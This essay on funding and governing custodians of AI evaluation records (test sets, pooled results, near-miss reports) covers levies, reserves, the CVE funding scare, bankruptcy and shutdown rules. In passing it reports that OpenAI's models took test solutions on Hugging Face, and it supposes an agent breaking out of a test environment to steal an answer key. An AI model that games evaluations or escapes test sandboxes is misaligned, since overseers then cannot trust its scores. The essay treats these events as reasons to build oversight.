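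METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though it accepts free access and computing credits. Donors support it instead, including the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme that awarded it about $17 million in 2024. The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and METR has disagreed publicly with Anthropic about risk. But donors have views too, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much research on catastrophic risks from AI. A custodian that relied on the same donors would face the same criticism, even if those donors never interfered. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support independent assessment on a large scale.

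With ordinary government funding, a custodian wouldn't have to rely on developers or donors, but it would face political pressure. In PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), for example, officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Separating the payer from the work

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would collect money from industry and spend some of it helping new auditing firms enter the market. Developers would no longer choose their own auditors, but the fee would be opt-in. Unless a law or a large customer required the audit, a developer that disliked its auditor's findings could presumably opt out, or threaten to.

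Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. A fund administrator would collect the money in advance, choose evaluators and pay them, and neither developers nor evaluators would have any part in governing it. It would sit under the body that licenses evaluators but have its own board. The money would go into five accounts:

- **Evaluation:** the regular work.
- **A protected reserve:** repeat tests and responses to incidents, which neither funders nor the original evaluators could veto.
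- **Shared methods and newcomers:** training, reusable tests and grants for new evaluators.
- **Public reporting:** combined findings from many evaluations.
- **Administration:** security, appeals and yearly audits of the fund.

The administrator would pay when an evaluator reached a milestone, such as handing over its evidence, and wouldn't need to see what the evidence showed.

A custodian could copy most of the arrangements for collecting money. Making developers pay in advance would remove their threat to leave. If a separate body collected the money, the staff who decide on access wouldn't need to know which developers had paid late or asked for a discount. The protected reserve would also be useful, since a custodian may suddenly have to replace a leaked test or hire an outside investigator. The weak point is the publicly accountable body that would approve the fund's budget, because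 the SEC already has that power over the PCAOB.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to bid for each assignment, with rotation among those that qualify, so that none grows too close to a developer. This suits evaluators, but rotating custodians would mean moving the secret files every few years and trusting each former custodian to delete its copy. Paying by milestone doesn't suit custodians either, because much of their job is to keep files safe when nothing is happening. If the administrator paid for each near-miss report, the custodian would gain from collecting trivial ones. The administrator would do better to pay a fixed sum for several years, and pay separately for work with a clear end, such as a new set of test questions.

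### A budget of $20 million a year

Suppose a custodian costs $20 million a year, slightly less than the yearly average of Meta's first payment into the Oversight Board's trust. An endowment would spare it from raising money every year. If the investments pay 4% after inflation, the endowment has to be

$$\frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.04} = \$500\text{ million}$$

At the same rate, $130 million would yield only $5.2 million a year, so the Oversight Board's trust is closer to an advance payment than to an endowment.

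Even $500 million might not be enough for a custodian of test sets if, as Esposito and Zhang argue, the cost of new questions rises faster and faster. If new questions cost $5 million a year at first, and that cost rises by 10% a year above inflation, they will cost nearly $10 million a year after seven years. Esposito and Zhang's evidence on what scarce experts earn comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, so the cost may be lower than they suggest, but it does seem to be rising.

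They also explain why a custodian probably can't cover this cost by selling its test results. In their model, a private test maker keeps only a share $\alpha$ of the value that a good test has for society. It invests until

$$\alpha V'(B)\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

where $I$ is the investment, $C$ its cost, $B$ the test's validity and $V$ the value of that validity to everyone. Society would gain from further investment, up to the point where the equation holds with $\alpha = 1$. If another $1 million of questions would be worth $3 million to the public but the maker could collect only a fifth of that, it would earn $600,000 and leave the questions unwritten. Somebody other than the test's customers therefore has to pay for part of it.

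Most custodians will have to rely on yearly contributions and a reserve. If the largest funder supplies a share $s$ of the budget $B$, and the custodian wants $T$ years to replace it, the reserve it needs is

$$R = s \times B \times T$$

With one funder supplying half of $20 million, two years' protection takes $0.5 \times 20 \times 2 = \$20$ million. A custodian that saved a tenth of its budget each year would need ten years to build that up. A cap on any one funder's share makes the target easier to reach:

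| Largest share allowed | Fewest possible funders | Yearly loss if the largest leaves | Reserve for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 25% | 4 | $5 million | $10 million |
| 20% | 5 | $4 million | $8 million |
| 10% | 10 | $2 million | $4 million |

A cap can also stop a new custodian from opening. Suppose small donors have promised $4 million a year and a foundation offers the other $16 million. Under a 20% cap, the custodian may accept only $1 million from the foundation, for a total of $5 million. A 50% cap for the first few years, lowered later, would be more realistic. The rule also needs a grace period, because if one of five equal funders leaves, the other four are each paying 25%.

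A cap on each funder's share doesn't protect a custodian from funders with the same interests. Five developers could each pay 20%, satisfy the cap and supply the whole budget. If they all objected to a publication and left together, the custodian would need $40 million to survive for two years. They might also all cut their funding without objecting to its work, for example if AI share prices fell. The custodian should also limit the total from developers, and count donated computing power at its market price, since losing it would be as disruptive as losing cash.

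A levy could raise the money at little cost to developers. Tech Policy Press published a plan in July 2025 under which each leading company would give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year, to a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Five companies at the bottom of that range, each with $19 billion in such spending, could cover a custodian's $20 million budget by giving about 0.02% of it. But under the plan developers would pay voluntarily, and their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, would provide the first money. If a legislature required developers to pay the same rate, they couldn't withhold the money when they disliked a finding.

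### The day the CVE catalogue nearly stopped

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE, is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number, so that security teams can all refer to it the same way. MITRE runs it under a contract with the American cybersecurity agency, CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding for the catalogue would run out the next day. The old records would stay online, but MITRE would add no new ones, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

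CISA extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* adds that the $57.8 million agreement already contained an option to continue until March 2026, so CISA could have prevented the alarm by using the option a few weeks earlier. The catalogue had plenty of users and a good reputation, but it still depended on one customer extending the contract by a fixed date.

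Supporters of the catalogue responded by looking for ways to make it less dependent on CISA. The CVE Foundation appeared within a day, and Security Magazine's *MITRE support extended 11 more months, yet uncertainty remains* (2025) describes its aim as securing the programme's long-term future and independence. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which it had been planning before the scare. CISA agreed that the programme needed "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship" and that its data should stay free. It also opposed privatising the programme, according to SecurityWeek. These principles are reasonable, but CISA was also defending its own role.

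The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. Brumfield, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract and, citing unnamed sources, that the programme seems to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Congress might go further. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, describes a June proposal to write CISA's role into law. By August officials were warning against rules too rigid for the programme to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. An AI custodian would have the same difficulty, since a law listing the kinds of near miss it could accept might be out of date within a year. The law could set the custodian's funding and confidentiality duties, and let the custodian set the categories.

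The catalogue's old records were never in much danger, because anyone could copy them. Volunteers can't keep copies of a secret test or a confidential report, so a custodian of such material has to arrange its own backups before a crisis.

### When deposits become assets

The risk in the CVE scare was that a service would stop, but when a custodian goes bankrupt, a buyer may also want its data. 23andMe, an American company that sold DNA tests by post, had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and their genetic data was its most valuable asset. Its privacy policy had warned that it might sell personal information in a bankruptcy, but few people who buy a DNA test expect that.

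Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. More than two dozen states sued to prevent a sale without customers' express consent. A non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, one of 23andMe's founders, later offered $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy. A judge approved the sale in June 2025. By then around 15% of customers had asked the company to delete their data, but it couldn't withdraw data from completed research.

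The result was better for customers than it might have been, largely because a founder happened to be willing to outbid a drug company. American bankruptcy law gives personal information some protection and lets the court appoint an ombudsman to examine a sale. Most near-miss reports and test questions aren't personal information, so these rules wouldn't cover them. A developer that wanted to pass a secret test would have the most to gain from buying it.

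A bankrupt custodian can sell only what it owns. If it holds deposits on trust, its creditors generally can't take them, which gives a trust a practical advantage over an ordinary company. A charity gives similar protection, because it has to pass its remaining assets to another body with a charitable purpose. A custodian that relies on contracts should take a limited licence to each deposit instead of ownership. It shouldn't count on a clause that ends the licence when it goes bankrupt, because American courts often refuse to enforce such clauses. It has to transfer the deposits earlier, for example when its reserve falls below a year's costs.

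A healthy custodian can also be sold. By early September 2026, Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models had taken test solutions in July. Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, announced the deal in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He promised that the platform, whose users share more than 500,000 datasets, would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it.

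These promises concern access to the platform, but a benchmark maker who keeps private test questions there would want to know who could read them. Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) reports that Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and calls itself the site's largest contributor of open models and data. The sale would therefore put other people's test sets on a site owned by a company with its own models to test. Nvidia had already joined a Hugging Face funding round in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9BN, says report* (2026), but a shareholder has much less control than an owner. There is no sign that Nvidia has misused anything or plans to.

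The deal also affects SAFE, the industry's planned exchange for incident reports, because Nvidia and Hugging Face both helped to draft it. If SAFE gave each company a vote, Nvidia would have two, so membership rules should count companies with the same owner as one member. A custodian should also give depositors several months' notice of any change of owner, let them withdraw their data before it happens, and rule out a sale to a developer. A promise on a company's blog isn't enough, because the company can drop it later.

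### Rules for closing down

A custodian should name its successor in its founding documents and have depositors consent to the transfer when they deposit their data, because nobody will have time to negotiate with dozens of depositors in the weeks before it closes. The successor needs the same properties as the original, including its own funding. The custodian should also set aside the cost of closing, for example $10 million to cover six months of a $20 million annual budget. The founding documents should forbid spending this reserve on anything else.

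The right treatment depends on the record:

| Record | Copies elsewhere | If a successor takes over | If nobody takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled results | Public copies of published scores, and an encrypted copy of the logs | It gets everything, under the old access rules | Leave the scores online and return the logs to whoever deposited them |
| Near-miss reports | One encrypted copy | It gets reports whose depositors have agreed | Publish the general lessons and destroy the reports |
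| Held-out test sets | One encrypted copy | It gets the live questions, if no developer controls it | Publish the harmless questions with their answers and destroy the dangerous ones |

When a custodian closes, publishing its test questions would let outsiders check the old scores. Publication ruins a test for future use, but a test without a custodian is of little use anyway. Returning the questions to their authors would keep the test usable, but it would also give control back to whoever commissioned the questions.

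Every extra copy is another target for thieves. A custodian can reduce the risk by encrypting the copy and dividing the key, so that no single organisation can open it. A standard method treats the key $k$ as a number and hides it in a curve:

$$f(x) = k + ax + bx^2$$

The custodian picks $a$ and $b$ at random and gives each of five institutions one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and reveal $k$, while two points are consistent with every possible key. (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.) The data would then survive if two institutions closed, and two dishonest ones couldn't read it. The five should be in different countries or have different funders, because otherwise one budget cut might close three of them.

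Deposits are hard to destroy because old files survive in backups and on staff laptops. If the custodian has encrypted every copy with the same key, it can destroy the key instead, but anyone who has already copied the readable text will keep that copy. For near-miss reports, the safest approach is NASA's, which is to return the names within days so that the custodian has none to sell or leak later.

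Destroying files can also look like concealment. A court may punish an organisation that deletes records relevant to a lawsuit, and a developer might welcome the loss of its old reports just as an investigation began. The custodian should therefore destroy files on a fixed schedule, stop when a court or investigator tells it to, and let an outside auditor confirm what it has deleted. Any law that makes reports privileged should state explicitly that the privilege survives a transfer. Otherwise a plaintiff could wait for the custodian to close and then seek the reports from its successor.

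### One custodian or several

A single custodian for all three kinds of record would be cheaper and would notice connections between them. When an agent breaks out of a test environment to steal an answer key, the event is a near miss, a leak of a test set and a reason to doubt a score. Staff who held all three records could act on it the same day. Three custodians would also need three boards and three security teams. If each had fixed costs of $3 million, those costs would take $9 million of the $20 million, rather than the $3 million needed for a single custodian.

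Splitting the three services among separate custodians does make it less likely that all of them will disappear at once. Suppose any custodian has a 5% chance of closing in a given year. If one custodian runs all three services, that is also the chance of losing them all. With three custodians, the chance that at least one closes rises to $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$, but the chance that all three close is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. This assumes that they close for unrelated reasons. If the same levy or foundation funds all three, most of this benefit is lost.

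Conflicts of interest are a better reason to split the records. A developer that reports a weakness in confidence would worry that the custodian might write test questions about it. Those questions could be very useful for safety, but the developer would get a lower score for having been honest and might not report next time. Staff who know about a developer's near misses might also read its test logs less fairly. Barring departments from sharing records could help, but outsiders would find it hard to check, and both departments would still answer to the same director.

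Near-miss reports should therefore have their own custodian. Test sets and pooled results can more safely share a custodian, because many of the results come from the tests and the same staff need to understand both. The combined body would be somewhat tempted to hide evidence that its questions were faulty. Public copies of the scores and outside checks on retired questions would limit this.

The two custodians could still warn each other. The one that holds the near-miss reports might tell the other that a particular test is no longer safe to use, without naming the developer or describing the event. There are so few developers that the recipient might guess which one was responsible, so the message should go only to the few people who can suspend the test. The custodians could share a building or a payroll office to save money, provided that neither could open the other's files or depended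 on the other's largest funder.
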